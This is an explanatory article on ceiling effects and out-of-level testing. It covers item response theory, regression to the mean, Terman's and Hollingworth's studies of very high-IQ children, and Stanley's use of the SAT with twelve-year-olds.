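# Out-of-level testing and ceiling effects: measuring ability beyond a test's range

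## What a ceiling effect is and how test scores are built

Out-of-level testing means giving someone a test built for a different age or grade. Psychologists studying exceptionally able children began doing this about a century ago. These children answered almost everything correctly on tests for their own age, and a nearly perfect score gives little idea of how much more a child could have done.

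Pupils who score at the 99th percentile on their school's yearly achievement test, higher than about 99 in 100 pupils in their grade, can get very different scores on a harder test. *Discovering highly gifted students* (Hansen, 1992) gives results for such pupils on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admission test meant for people several years older and scored from 200 to 800. About 1% scored above 700, 2% scored 300 or below, and most of the others scored between 410 and 600. These pupils already differed when they took the grade-level test, but it had too few hard questions to show the difference.

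A ceiling effect is the bunching of scores near a test's maximum, where real differences in ability no longer show in the scores. Duke TIP's *Gifted Education*, a leaflet from a Duke University programme for talented pupils, compares grade-level testing to measuring every child's height with a four-foot stick. The comparison is useful, but a ceiling is usually less abrupt than it suggests. Coe (2025), research director of the British organisation Evidence Based Education, describes a reading test taken by 1,254 Year 6 pupils (aged ten or eleven). Only 6 got full marks, but the scores were concentrated towards the top. To reproduce that pattern in a simulation, Coe had to aim all 50 questions at the bottom half of the ability range, which gave a pupil in the top quarter at least a 78% chance of answering each question correctly. Few pupils get full marks on such a test, but the high scores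 still lie closer together than the pupils' abilities do.

Scores can also level off because people have reached an asymptote, a level of performance they cannot pass even with more practice. *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) separates asymptotes from ceiling effects, which are limits of the test. If a runner's lap times level off because the runner cannot go faster, a better stopwatch would not change that. AI researchers now face the same question of whether the limit is in the test or in the systems when all the best systems score near the top of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They call this clustering near the top saturation.

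An "above-level" test is one built for older people. "Out-of-level" is a broader term, but in American special education it most commonly refers to a test from below the pupil's own grade, according to NCEO, a research centre on educational outcomes at the University of Minnesota. Seventeen states used such tests in 2003–04 as one way of including pupils with disabilities in state testing.

### Raw scores, norms and IQ

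A raw score is the number of questions someone answers correctly, or the points they earn. It means little on its own, because 36 out of 40 may be brilliant or ordinary depending on the questions. Publishers therefore give a new test to a sample of people, called a norm group, and rank everyone else's raw scores against theirs. OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, notes that norms describe what a group knows and don't set a standard for what it should know. The simplest score based on norms is the percentile, the percentage of the norm group that scored lower. Percentiles reported in whole numbers stop at 99, so the best pupil in a hundred and the best in a hundred thousand get the same score.

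The early Stanford-Binet, the American version of Alfred Binet's intelligence scale for children, used ratio IQ. The examiner divided a child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125. This is easy to explain to parents, but it doesn't work for adults. Their performance on these tests does not keep rising with age, so a mental age of sixty would not show that a forty-year-old is unusually able.

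The American psychologist David Wechsler compared people with their own age group instead. His deviation quotient did away with mental age and corrected for abilities that change as people grow older, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David*. Deviation IQs have a mean of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Someone who scores 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 98% of people the same age.

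The same IQ score can mean different things as a ratio IQ and as a deviation IQ. A ratio IQ of 160 describes a ten-year-old who performs like an average sixteen-year-old. A deviation IQ of 160 is a score that about one person in 31,600 reaches, if scores follow the bell curve. Ordinary norm groups are too small to check this. In a sample of 2,000 people of one age, the bell curve predicts about 45 above 130 and 3 above 145. It would take about sixteen such samples to expect one person above 160. The size of the norm group therefore limits a test's range, as does the difficulty of its questions. A publisher who prints scores as high as 160 is relying more on the assumed shape of the curve than on results from people who took the test.

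### Why error grows near the top

Percentiles and deviation IQs compare people with other people. Item response theory compares people with questions, which psychologists call items. It is a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, working from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, begins with the simplest member, the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

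P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is 3 units higher, it is 95%, and at 5 units higher it is 99.3%. The zero point is arbitrary, and testers often set it at the average ability of some group. Partchev notes that most people fall between −3 and +3.

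The model also gives the precision of the result. Each item contributes information equal to P(1−P), which is greatest, at 0.25, when the person has an even chance. There is a plain reason for this. If a tester is already almost sure that someone will answer correctly, seeing the correct answer changes very little. Adding up the information from all the items gives the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the gap between a measured score and the true one:

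standard error = 1 / √(sum of P(1−P) over all items)

Suppose that a test has 40 items, all of difficulty 0, and that a second test has 40 items of difficulty 3. The formulas give these results for people at three levels of ability:

| Ability | Easy test: expected score | Easy test: standard error | Hard test: expected score | Hard test: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 0.74 |
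| 3 | 38.1 | 0.74 | 20.0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 39.7 | 1.94 | 35.2 | 0.49 |

On the easy test, the people at abilities 3 and 5 differ by less than two marks. The person at 5 gets a perfect score about three times in four and the person at 3 about one time in seven, so a perfect score could easily have come from either. On the hard test they are 15 marks apart. But someone of average ability gets only about two items right on the hard test, and the error at that level is more than double what it is on the easy test.

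Lengthening the easy test is a poor substitute for using the hard one, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. Doubling the test to 80 items of difficulty 0 cuts the error at ability 3 from 0.74 to 0.53. Matching the hard test's error of 0.32 would take about 220 easy items at ability 3 and about 1,500 at ability 5. Dexterities' *Test and item information functions in dexter* (2018), a guide to testing software, gives 2/√k as the smallest possible error for k items under this model. For 40 items that is 0.32, so the hard test is already as precise at ability 3 as any 40-item test can be.

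A test designer with only 40 items has to choose how difficult to make them. Twenty items at difficulty 0 and twenty at difficulty 3 give an error of about 0.41 from ability 0 to ability 3, which is larger than the smallest error of either test but much more even. An adaptive test partly avoids this choice by picking each new item based on the answers so far. Ordinary exams tend to concentrate their items at middle difficulties. In the exam that *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyses, most item difficulties are close to the median student's ability, and the exam separates people less sharply at very high and very low ability.

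The most common way to estimate ability is to find the value that makes the observed answers most likely. For someone who got everything right, a higher ability always fits slightly better, so the estimate goes to infinity, as Partchev shows. Software can report a finite number only by adding an assumption about how ability is distributed, and on a short test that assumption strongly affects the result. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a short, easy test on which 298 of 1,000 people answered every item correctly. Its model puts people on a bounded scale of mastery, and the data alone could not place these 298 to within a third of that scale. The paper also warns that in this model the usual information-based standard error would be near zero for these people, even though the test revealed the least about them.

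More detailed statistical models can still help distinguish between pupils whose scores are just short of perfect. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (2019) applied item response theory to 1,893 high achievers in grades four to six who had taken an above-level test, to try to widen the range of their ability estimates. Models that give some items more weight than others can separate two pupils with equal raw scores by which items each got right, unless both scores are perfect.

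### What a ceiling does to averages, correlations and growth

A ceiling also distorts statistics calculated from the scores. Averages come out too low because the ceiling lowers the highest scores and leaves the rest unchanged, but it distorts the spread of scores more. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of ageing, used simulated test scores and recorded every score above 33 as 33. The median stayed fairly accurate and the mean fell, but the variance, the square of the standard deviation, was very inaccurate. Researchers comparing age groups on such a test could conclude that the high-scoring group is more uniform than it is.

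Wang and colleagues measured these effects by simulating 200 people tested on five occasions, and repeated the simulation 500 times. True scores rose in a straight line from an average of 7.5 to an average of 12.5. They then imposed a ceiling at 13, which affected 43% of the scores by the fifth occasion. The ceiling lowered the average on that occasion from 12.5 to 11.7 and the variance from 7.2 to 3.0. Correlations, which express how closely two sets of scores go together, changed less. By their figures, the correlation between the first and last occasions fell only from about 0.67 to 0.60.

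Estimates of growth were less accurate. The true gain was 5.0 points, but the estimated gain was 4.16. Growth was linear in the simulation but appeared to slow over time, and a standard statistical comparison favored a curve over a straight line in all 500 repetitions. The simulation also had no link between where people started and how much they gained, but the analysis found a strong negative correlation of −0.60 because the scores of people who started high could not rise any further. A researcher who did not suspect the ceiling might have reported that able people learn more slowly, or that weaker people were catching up.

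In the simulation, the method that worked was a Tobit model, which comes from economics and treats a score at the ceiling as "this much or more". Dropping everyone who hit the ceiling did not work well because it removes mostly strong performers, and treating their scores as missing left similar errors. The Tobit model has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution, and the simulated data were generated to match that assumption.

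How much ceilings matter in schools depends on the comparison. Coe finds that the mild ceilings common in school tests make little difference to a test's reliability or to its correlations with other measures, but that they can distort comparisons of progress. If the highest- and lowest-attaining Year 6 classes in his analysis had made equal real gains, the progress of the high class would have looked only 64% as large. Koedel and Betts, in *Value-Added to What*, found that ceilings barely changed teacher ratings based on pupils' gains over a wide range of severity, and changed them significantly only as tests approached the easiness of minimum-competency exams. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Coe compared the two extreme classes while Koedel and Betts looked at teachers' ratings in general. Coe's comparison is more relevant to the study of exceptional ability, because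 the people of interest are all at the extreme.

The 40-item example shows why comparisons between groups go wrong near the ceiling. On the easy test, groups at abilities 0 and 2 differ by about 15 marks, while groups at abilities 3 and 5, which are just as far apart in ability, differ by 1.6 marks.

### Regression to the mean

A ceiling makes high scores underestimate ability. This is easy to confuse with the effect of selecting people for very high scores, which tend to overestimate their ability. Every score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as a good night's sleep, a lucky guess or a question on a favourite topic. People selected this way have, on average, had more good luck than bad. That luck does not carry over to another test, so their average score moves back towards the population average. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens even if the people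 themselves have not changed.

Its size depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and not from error. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, give the formula:

expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

If a test has a mean of 100 and a high reliability of 0.9, someone with an observed IQ of 150 has an expected true score of 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145. The true score could easily be anywhere from about 136 to 154. When a measure is less reliable, the expected score is much closer to the mean. Revelle and Condon give the example of baseball batting averages, which have a year-to-year reliability of about 0.38. A player who hits .343 in a league that averages .260 should expect to hit about .291 the following year.

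The formula has two weaknesses near the top of a test. First, it uses a single reliability for everyone, but the 40-item example shows that the error is larger where items are too easy, so a very high score may need a stronger correction than the published reliability implies. Second, it requires a mean to regress towards. If the child who scored 150 comes from a group that averages 120, the expected true score is 147. The choice of mean makes little difference here, but the formula can't be used for a test-taker who belongs to no population with a known average.

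A ceiling can make a very high score understate someone's ability, while selecting people for their high scores tends to make those scores overstate it. Nobody can tell from a single score which effect is larger. A second, harder test helps with both problems. It can measure higher levels of ability, and its random errors are separate from the first test's, so the luck that helped someone get selected does not carry over.

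### Getting past the top

The quickest way to get harder questions is to use an existing test for older people. Its items are of known quality and it has a norm group, but that group is older than the children being tested. A child's score can be compared with those of seventeen-year-olds, but finding out how rare it is among children requires testing many children. *The Best-Kept Secret in Gifted Education* (Shoplik, 2016) describes how pupils crowded at the upper end of the grade-level test usually spread out into a new bell curve on the harder one. University-run talent searches have worked this way for about fifty years, and *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) discusses what ordinary schools can learn from them.

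Publishers have also raised a test's maximum score without changing its questions. They do this with extended norms, which are tables published after the test that give standard scores above the original maximum. Extended norms can recover real information if the original table stopped too soon. For example, if everyone with 35 or more marks out of 40 received the same top score, a longer table could distinguish between marks from 35 to 40. But extended norms add no items, so the measurement error at each level of ability stays the same.

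Writing new, harder items reduces the error, but these items are hard to try out, because almost everybody fails an item that separates the very best from the merely excellent. If 1,000 people of ability 0 try an item of difficulty 5, the model predicts about seven correct answers. That is too few to estimate the item's difficulty well, and some of them may be guesses. Test developers therefore have to find able people to try the items on, often before they have a good way of identifying such people.

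Each of these methods can leave a tester with two tests on separate scales. Linking puts scores from different tests on one scale through shared items or shared test-takers. Partchev describes linking through shared items, called anchor items. Suppose nine-year-olds take an easy test and thirteen-year-olds a hard one, with ten items in common, and the software sets each group's average ability to zero. The common items might have an average difficulty of 1.0 for the younger children and −0.5 for the older ones. Because the items are the same, the older group must be 1.5 units more able, and adding 1.5 to every difficulty and ability estimate from the hard test puts both tests on the younger children's scale. After that, it no longer matters much which test a person takes. Partchev gives the example of a boy of average ability who gets about 15 of 20 items right on easy tests and about 5 on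 hard ones. His estimated ability is near zero in both cases.

All of this assumes measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing, in the same way, in two groups. An algebra question may require ingenuity from an eleven-year-old who has never seen the notation, but only memory from a sixteen-year-old who practised it last week. To find such items, testers check whether people from the two groups with the same estimated ability do equally well on each item. Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, examined this question for tests given to children younger than the intended examinees. Such items can also distort linking. If several of the ten anchor items cover material that the thirteen-year-olds have studied in class, those items will be easier for them than ability alone would make them, and the calculated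 gap of 1.5 will be too large.

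## Terman and Hollingworth: children at the top of the Stanford-Binet

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the Stanford-Binet in 1916. Five years later he began using it to find a thousand or more California schoolchildren with very high IQs, whom he planned to follow into adult life. Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, studied a much smaller number of children with even higher scores. Both found that the scale had too few hard questions for the children they most wanted to measure.

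### How Terman chose the children

*Mental and Physical Traits of a Thousand Gifted Children* (Terman, 1925) describes a search for children well within the top 1% in intelligence. Test blanks alone for California's roughly 500,000 pupils in grades one to eight would have cost more than Terman's whole budget. He therefore kept mainly to Los Angeles, San Francisco and the cities across the bay, and asked teachers to do the first sorting.

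In grades three to eight, each teacher named up to three of the brightest pupils in the class, the youngest pupil, and the brightest pupil from the previous half-year's class. These children, usually 6% to 8% of the pupils, took the National Intelligence Test, a group test. At first those in the top 5% for their age, and later those in the top 10%, went on to a shortened Stanford-Binet, which an examiner gave to one child at a time. Children who scored at least 130 on the short version took the full one, where the standard for admission was 140. The search covered about 168,000 pupils, and 649 qualified, or one in 258.

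The most useful nomination was of the youngest child in the class, which required no judgment from the teacher. Of the children found through the nomination forms, teachers had listed 19.7% only as the youngest in the class and 15.7% only as the brightest. Terman concluded that checking the birth dates in the register was a better way to find the brightest child in a class than asking the teacher. A child who is young for the grade has often been promoted early, and teachers tended to judge what pupils could do without allowing for their age.

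Some children got in by luck, including one whom a messenger brought by mistake in place of a nominated pupil. To find out how many children the method missed, a colleague of Terman's gave the group test to every pupil in grades two to six of seven Santa Barbara schools. Terman estimated that 12 of them would have met the standard, including 3 whom their teachers had not named. A second search of two good schools in Los Angeles and San Francisco added 10 children to the 40 already found there. Terman concluded that he had found at least 80% of the eligible children and possibly 90%. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) gives only the higher figure, which seems optimistic given these checks. Terman expected shyness, laziness and poor adaptation to school to be more common among the children he missed, so his group probably looks a little better adjusted than gifted children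 in general.

Volunteers and high school principals found more children elsewhere in the state, and some brothers and sisters joined later. By 1928 the study had 1,528 members. Of these, 1,070 had qualified on the Stanford-Binet and nearly all the others on a group test for high school pupils.

### Too few hard tasks

The 1916 Stanford-Binet was a set of short tasks grouped by age. Each task a child passed added a few months to the child's mental age. The two hardest groups, for years 16 and 18, had six tasks each, such as repeating seven digits backwards. Each task was worth five months in the year-16 group and six months in the year-18 group, so someone who passed every task had a mental age of 19 years and 6 months.

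Because a ratio IQ divides mental age by actual age, this fixed maximum gave older children a lower ceiling. The highest IQ was 195 for a child of exactly ten, about 163 at twelve and 150 at thirteen. At fourteen it was 139, so a fourteen-year-old who passed every task would have scored one point below Terman's standard. He lowered the standard for older children in small steps, from 139 just after the eleventh birthday to 132 just before the fourteenth, and did not use the scale with anyone older.

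Lowering the standard let in more of the older children, but it did not show how able they were. The scale began to underestimate children well before they passed every task. Normally an examiner goes on to harder tasks until the child fails them all, and a bright child earns a few extra months of mental age from scattered passes. If the scale ends while the child is still passing some tasks, those extra months are lost. Terman and his assistant Florence Goodenough estimated what children would have earned from harder tasks that did not exist, based on how quickly the number of passes fell from one age group of tasks to the next. Their table added 3 months of mental age for a child who passed five of the top twelve tasks and 3 more for each further pass, up to 24 months for all twelve.

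A ten-year-old who passes everything up to year 14, five tasks in the year-16 group and three in the year-18 group has a mental age of 17 years and 7 months and a ratio IQ of 176. The correction for eight passes adds 12 months to the mental age, which raises the IQ to 186.

The correction raised the average IQ of the 643 children in Terman's main group only from 148.3 to 151.3, but its effect was much larger at the top. The number of children at 170 or above rose from 21 to 43, and the number at 180 or above rose from 5 to 15. Ten of those fifteen children therefore reached 180 only through an estimate of how they would have done on tasks they were not given. The correction was reasonable on average, since it removed most of the differences between age groups that the ceiling had created. It is much weaker evidence about any particular child, because two children who passed the same number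 of tasks may differ in how many harder ones they could have done.

The high school pupils had taken the Terman Group Test, which had an even lower ceiling. Their average IQ was 142.6 and none scored above 169, while the children who took the Stanford-Binet averaged 151.0. Terman and Oden report that the high school group later turned out to be at least as highly selected as the other, and they blame the difference on the group test's "inadequate top". The spread of scores supports this explanation, since the standard deviation was 4.8 points in the high school group and 10.6 in the Stanford-Binet group, even though both had about the same lower cutoff.

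### Comparing gifted ten-year-olds with eighth-graders

Terman also wanted to know how much the children had learned at school. He and two colleagues wrote the Stanford Achievement Test, a battery covering reading, arithmetic, language and spelling, partly because no existing test was reliable enough for this purpose. It is unrelated to the SAT. One version was for grades two and three, and a longer one for grades four to eight. In 1922, 565 of the gifted children took the battery along with a separate test of general knowledge.

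On average, the children had mastered schoolwork about 40% beyond the norm for their age, but their schools had placed them only 14% ahead. A ten-year-old working at the level of a fourteen-year-old would typically have been in class with eleven-year-olds. A test containing only work from the child's grade could not have shown the size of this gap.

Even this battery was too easy for the oldest children. Terman expressed the results as quotients, which work like ratio IQs. The boys' average reading quotient was 151 at ages eight and nine, 138 at twelve, and 131 at thirteen and fourteen. Terman's explanations for the decline were that the brightest older children had already gone on to high school, where the main search did not reach them, and that the norms above age fourteen were only projections. The standard deviation of the quotients also fell, from 13.2 at age eight to 4.2 at thirteen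 and fourteen. Some narrowing is expected because the same difference in months is a smaller fraction of an older child's age, but that alone would have left a standard deviation of about 8. A ceiling could explain the rest, although the loss of the brightest pupils to high school would have had a similar effect.

James DeVoss, one of Terman's graduate students, ran into this ceiling when he tried to find out whether gifted children's abilities are more uneven across subjects than other children's. He already had data on 96 ordinary eighth-graders from Palo Alto. He decided against comparing them with gifted eighth-graders because too many of the gifted children would have scored at or near the top of the test battery. A child who gets the maximum score in both reading and arithmetic appears equally good at both, even if the child is much better at one.

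DeVoss instead chose 100 gifted children whose mental age was between 14 years and 15 years 5 months, roughly the level of an eighth-grader. Their average age was 9.86 years and their average IQ was 149.4. They were in the third to eighth grades, and the average was the fifth. Most of them were taking an above-level test, since the battery ran several grades beyond their own. Julian Stanley later did something similar on a much larger scale when he gave the SAT to twelve-year-olds.

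To compare subjects with each other, DeVoss converted every score into a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the child's group. He could then subtract a child's score in one subject from the score in another. Some of this difference is only measurement error, so he used a method devised by Terman's colleague Truman Kelley to estimate how much. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them, then:

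spread of differences from error alone = √(2 − r₁ − r₂)

spread of differences actually expected = √(2 − 2r₁₂)

Among the gifted children, the reliabilities of the paragraph reading and arithmetic computation tests were 0.768 and 0.898, so error alone would produce a spread of 0.58 in the differences between the two scores. The correlation between the tests was only 0.25, which gives an actual spread of about 1.22, so the children's real abilities in the two subjects must have differed. DeVoss used Kelley's table, which converts the ratio of the two spreads into a percentage, and concluded that about 35% of the differences were more than error could explain.

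The method also showed how an individual child's abilities differed between subjects. One eleven-year-old girl in the seventh grade, with an IQ of 142, scored 3.29 standard deviations above the gifted group's average in paragraph reading and 0.72 above it in computation. The gap of 2.57 was more than six times its probable error, an older measure of uncertainty equal to about two-thirds of a standard error.

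On the pairs of tests that both groups took, an average of 30.7% of the gifted children's score differences were larger than error would produce, compared with 28.2% of the eighth-graders'. DeVoss took this as a sign that gifted children are slightly more specialised. But his tests were not equally reliable, and when he estimated the results for equally reliable tests, the figures were 28.9% and 27.8%. The groups then hardly differed, with the gifted children more uneven on 13 pairs of tests, the eighth-graders more uneven on 12, and the two equal on 3. The eighth-graders had also spent more years in school, which could have made their abilities either more or less even. The study's more lasting contribution is its design, which made the comparison possible by matching children to the test's range regardless of age or grade.

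### A harder test for the grown-up group

By 1940 the members of Terman's group were about thirty years old on average, and a test meant for ordinary adults would have bunched their scores near its maximum, as the Terman Group Test had done. Terman wrote the Concept Mastery Test for them, using one form around 1940 and a second in the 1950s. In one part, people decide whether two words mean the same or the opposite, and in the other they complete analogies that draw on many fields. The items are difficult because they use rare words and ideas that only widely read people are likely to know, so it is fairly easy to add harder ones.

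It also makes the test heavily verbal. During the 1921 search, Terman had considered screening every pupil with a five-minute test of opposites, but decided against it because critics would have said his group was made up of verbally gifted children. His adult test relied on the same kind of question. A scientist who read little outside one field might do worse on it than a journalist of similar general ability.

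The test detected ability that people's careers did not show. Terman and Oden describe a man who took five years to finish high school, left college within a year and worked as a bus boy, cook and labourer. On the 1940 Concept Mastery Test he scored far above the average for Stanford seniors.

The adult results raised the question of whether the group had declined. A memoir of Terman published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024) mentions "a certain small regression of the top group toward mediocrity", but adds that the follow-up strengthened his belief that intelligence is stable. Quinn McNemar, a psychologist and statistician at Stanford, wrote a separate chapter on the subject in the 1947 volume. A real loss of ability is only one possible cause of a lower average in adulthood.

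Regression to the mean would lower the average on its own. If the Stanford-Binet had a reliability of 0.9, a group with an average IQ of 151 would have an expected true average of about 146, so it would lose about 5 points on a second test even if nobody had changed. The starting average also includes 3 points added to correct for the scale's lack of hard tasks, and any error in that correction would look like a change in the children.

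People's relative standing also changes as they grow up. If childhood IQ correlates 0.75 with adult IQ, a group of children averaging 151 would be expected to average about 138 as adults. This larger drop includes real changes in relative standing, but it doesn't mean that intelligence fades in gifted people. The children were chosen when they were far ahead, and some of those who missed the cut later caught up or passed them. A study that follows only the selected children will leave out those corresponding rises.

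A ceiling on the adult test would lower the average further, and it is the only cause that a harder test can remove. The Concept Mastery Test could therefore help rule out a ceiling, but to separate the other causes, researchers still had to estimate reliability and know how an adult vocabulary score corresponds to a childhood IQ.

### Hollingworth's children above 180

Hollingworth's *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (1942), which her husband completed after her death in 1939, describes twelve children she had found in 23 years. She met the first, Child E, in November 1916, when she was teaching a course on children with intellectual disabilities and wanted her students to see a very bright child for contrast. Two teachers suggested him. He was 8 years and 4 months old, and testing him to the limits of the new Stanford-Binet took two full class periods.

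Child E's IQ came out at 187. Hollingworth regarded this as a minimum because he had "exhausted the scale without being fully measured by it". He had not passed everything, however. He was 100 months old, so his mental age was 187 months, or 15 years and 7 months, which is almost four years short of the scale's maximum. He had probably passed some of the hardest tasks and failed others at the point where the scale ended. Terman's later correction would have added little to a score like this, because a child with that mental age could have passed only a few of the top twelve tasks unless he had missed several easier ones. Hollingworth was right that 187 was a minimum, but the scale itself gives no reason to think that it was far too low.

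Tests with higher ceilings were the better way to find out. Child E later took examinations for college freshmen and the Army Alpha, which the US Army had written to sort recruits in the First World War.

Terman and Oden describe a boy who scored above 180 on the Stanford-Binet at seven. At eleven he took the Army Alpha and scored well above the median for university graduate students. At twelve he took a test by the psychologist Edward Thorndike meant for high school graduates, and did as well as superior candidates for a PhD. He finished high school at thirteen and college at sixteen. His childhood IQ compared him with average children through an extrapolated scale. The later results are easier to interpret because they compared him directly with adults selected for academic ability, but they did not show how rare his ability was at his age.

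Hollingworth's count does not show how rare these children are. She searched mostly in what she calls "odd" moments, and systematically only when she needed pupils for special classes. She says there were certainly others she had not found.

### Why so many children scored above 180

Hollingworth estimated that a child like E occurs about once in a million. She took this figure from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose highest class of ability contained one person in a million, and placed E well inside that class. By her own numbers, such a child would be much rarer. She used a probable error of 8 IQ points for the population, meaning that half of all children score within 8 points of 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12. E's score of 187 is then more than seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only about one child in nine trillion would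 score that high, and far fewer than nine trillion children have ever lived.

According to a note in the book, the larger sample tested for the 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet suggested a probable error of about 11, or a standard deviation of about 16. Terman and Oden report similar figures from a Scottish study that tried to test every child born on four days of 1926 and missed only one of 875. The standard deviation was 15.9 for boys and 15.2 for girls. With a standard deviation of 16.3, a score of 187 would occur once in 21 million children, which is more believable but still much rarer than Hollingworth thought.

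The table shows how many of 168,000 children would reach each score if IQs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16, and how many children in the main group from Terman's search actually did.

| IQ at or above | Predicted by the bell curve | Found, original scores | Found, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,043 | 571 | 621 |
| 160 | 15 | 74 | 113 |
| 170 | 1 | 21 | 43 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 5 | 15 |

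Terman found fewer children at 140 than the curve predicts, as expected from a search that missed some. At 180, he found about 100 times as many as predicted, or 300 times as many after his correction. A few were younger siblings not yet at school, but not enough to explain the excess.

Part of the explanation is that a ratio IQ compares two ages and was never designed to show a child's rank. Ratio IQs would follow one bell curve only if the spread of mental ages grew in proportion to actual age, and there is no reason why it should. Suppose the standard deviation of IQs is 12 at some ages and 20 at others, with half the children in each group. The overall standard deviation is then about 16.5, and a bell curve with that spread would put one child in 1.6 million above 180. In the mixed population, the proportion is one in 63,000, because nearly all the very high scores come from the ages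 with the wider spread.

The units at the top of the scale were also partly arbitrary. Average performance on tests like these stops rising at around the end of adolescence, so a mental age of nineteen does not describe what an average nineteen-year-old can do. The number of months of mental age credited for a hard task depended on how the scale was constructed. Each pass in the year-18 group added 5 IQ points for a ten-year-old and would have added 6 for Child E. A child who was good at the two or three kinds of task that happened to be in the top group could gain many points.

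Some of these children may also have developed early without ending up equally far ahead. A six-year-old with a ratio IQ of 180 performs like a child of almost eleven. To keep the same IQ at twelve, the child would need a mental age above 21, higher than the scale went. Scores could also rise, as they did for one boy in Terman's study who scored 140 at five and 162 at eleven.

Ratio IQs can be roughly converted to modern scores by matching their rarity. Between 5 and 15 children in 168,000 reached 180, or about one in 34,000 to one in 11,000. On a modern scale with a standard deviation of 15, scores that rare are about 156 to 160. A ratio IQ of 180 from this period should therefore not be read as a deviation IQ of 180, which only about one person in 21 million would reach. The same caution applies to comparing these children with those who score above 160 on the extended norms of recent tests.

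### The two missed Nobel laureates

The best-known criticism of Terman's study is that it turned away two boys who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. In the usual version, as told in an article in the magazine Nautilus, Alvarez took Terman's test at about age ten and scored too low to get in. He became one of the leading experimental physicists of the century and won the prize in 1968. None of the children Terman selected ever won a Nobel Prize.

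Ordinary measurement error is a more likely reason than the scale's ceiling. With a reliability of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 16, the standard error is about 5 points, so a boy with a true IQ of 145 would have a 16% chance of scoring below the cut-off of 140, and a boy with a true IQ of 135 would have an 84% chance. The ceiling is unlikely to have mattered because the scale could give a ten-year-old an IQ of up to 195. One close to the cut-off would have a mental age of about fourteen, which he could reach without passing most of the hardest tasks.

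Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) argue in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold...* that even a perfectly accurate test might have missed both future laureates. They simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates with a model that included the reliability of the IQ scores and the relation between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. The simulated study was unlikely to select the two, mainly because so few people win the prize and Terman required such a high IQ. The changes needed to select one or both of them would have been impractical.

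Terman selected 649 of 168,000 children, or about 0.4%. Suppose that each selected child was 50 times as likely to win a Nobel Prize as each child he left out, a very strong relation. Because so few children were selected, they would still produce only about 16% of the winners. If two children from the whole population went on to win, the chance that Terman missed both would be about 70%. Even if the selected children were 100 times as likely to win, he would miss both about half the time.

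This is why the two rejections don't prove that IQ tests are worthless. A test can be strongly related to later achievement and still miss most of the highest achievers when it selects such a small group. But for the same reason, a high IQ cut-off is a poor way to find future geniuses, since most of them will be among the far more numerous children below it. Warne and colleagues accept this, and conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring several abilities as well as traits other than ability.

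How much of the criticism Terman deserves depends on his aim. Terman and Oden write that the cut-off of 140 was arbitrary and not based on the assumption that children above it were potential geniuses. But Terman published the results in a series called *Genetic Studies of Genius*, and the preface to its first volume says the book is mainly about the nature of genius. This gave readers some reason to expect a Nobel laureate among the children.

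## Giving the SAT to twelve-year-olds

In the summer of 1968 Doris Lidtke, a computer science instructor at Towson State University, was helping with a course for local students at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. One of them, an eighth-grader named Joseph Bates, was so far ahead that she mentioned him to Julian Stanley, a Johns Hopkins psychologist who had worked mostly on measurement and statistics. In his chapter of Benbow and Lubinski's *Intellectual Talent* (1996), Stanley admits he was reluctant to get involved. Bates was already taking college courses, and Stanley reasoned that a boy who could handle college work could also handle college admission tests.

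Bates took the SAT in March 1969, aged 13 years and 5 months, without any practice materials. Stanley's *The Predictive Value of the SAT for Brilliant Seventh- and Eighth-Graders* gives his scores as 669 in mathematics and 590 on the verbal part. College-bound boys in their last year of high school averaged below 500 in mathematics. Bates also scored 772 on the harder of two College Board mathematics achievement tests and 752 on the physics test. The high schools Stanley approached would not let him take mainly advanced courses, so he enrolled at Johns Hopkins and did well there. In 1970 Stanley tested another eighth-grader and got very similar results.

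Leta Hollingworth had given college tests to Child E half a century earlier, but she found such children one at a time, and Stanley wanted to test hundreds at once. He set up the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in September 1971 with a grant from the Spencer Foundation.

Terman's work influenced Stanley's choice of the SAT. According to Nature (2016), Stanley suspected that Terman would have found Shockley and Alvarez if he had had a reliable test of quantitative reasoning. This is doubtful, given how few children Terman selected. Stanley also had practical reasons for his choice. A school psychologist needed a whole morning to give one child the Stanford-Binet, which produced a single IQ. The SAT could be given to a hall full of children in 150 minutes and produced separate scores for mathematical and verbal ability. In SMPY's 1976 search, the two scores correlated at only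 0.55 among boys and 0.47 among girls, so many children were much better at one than the other.

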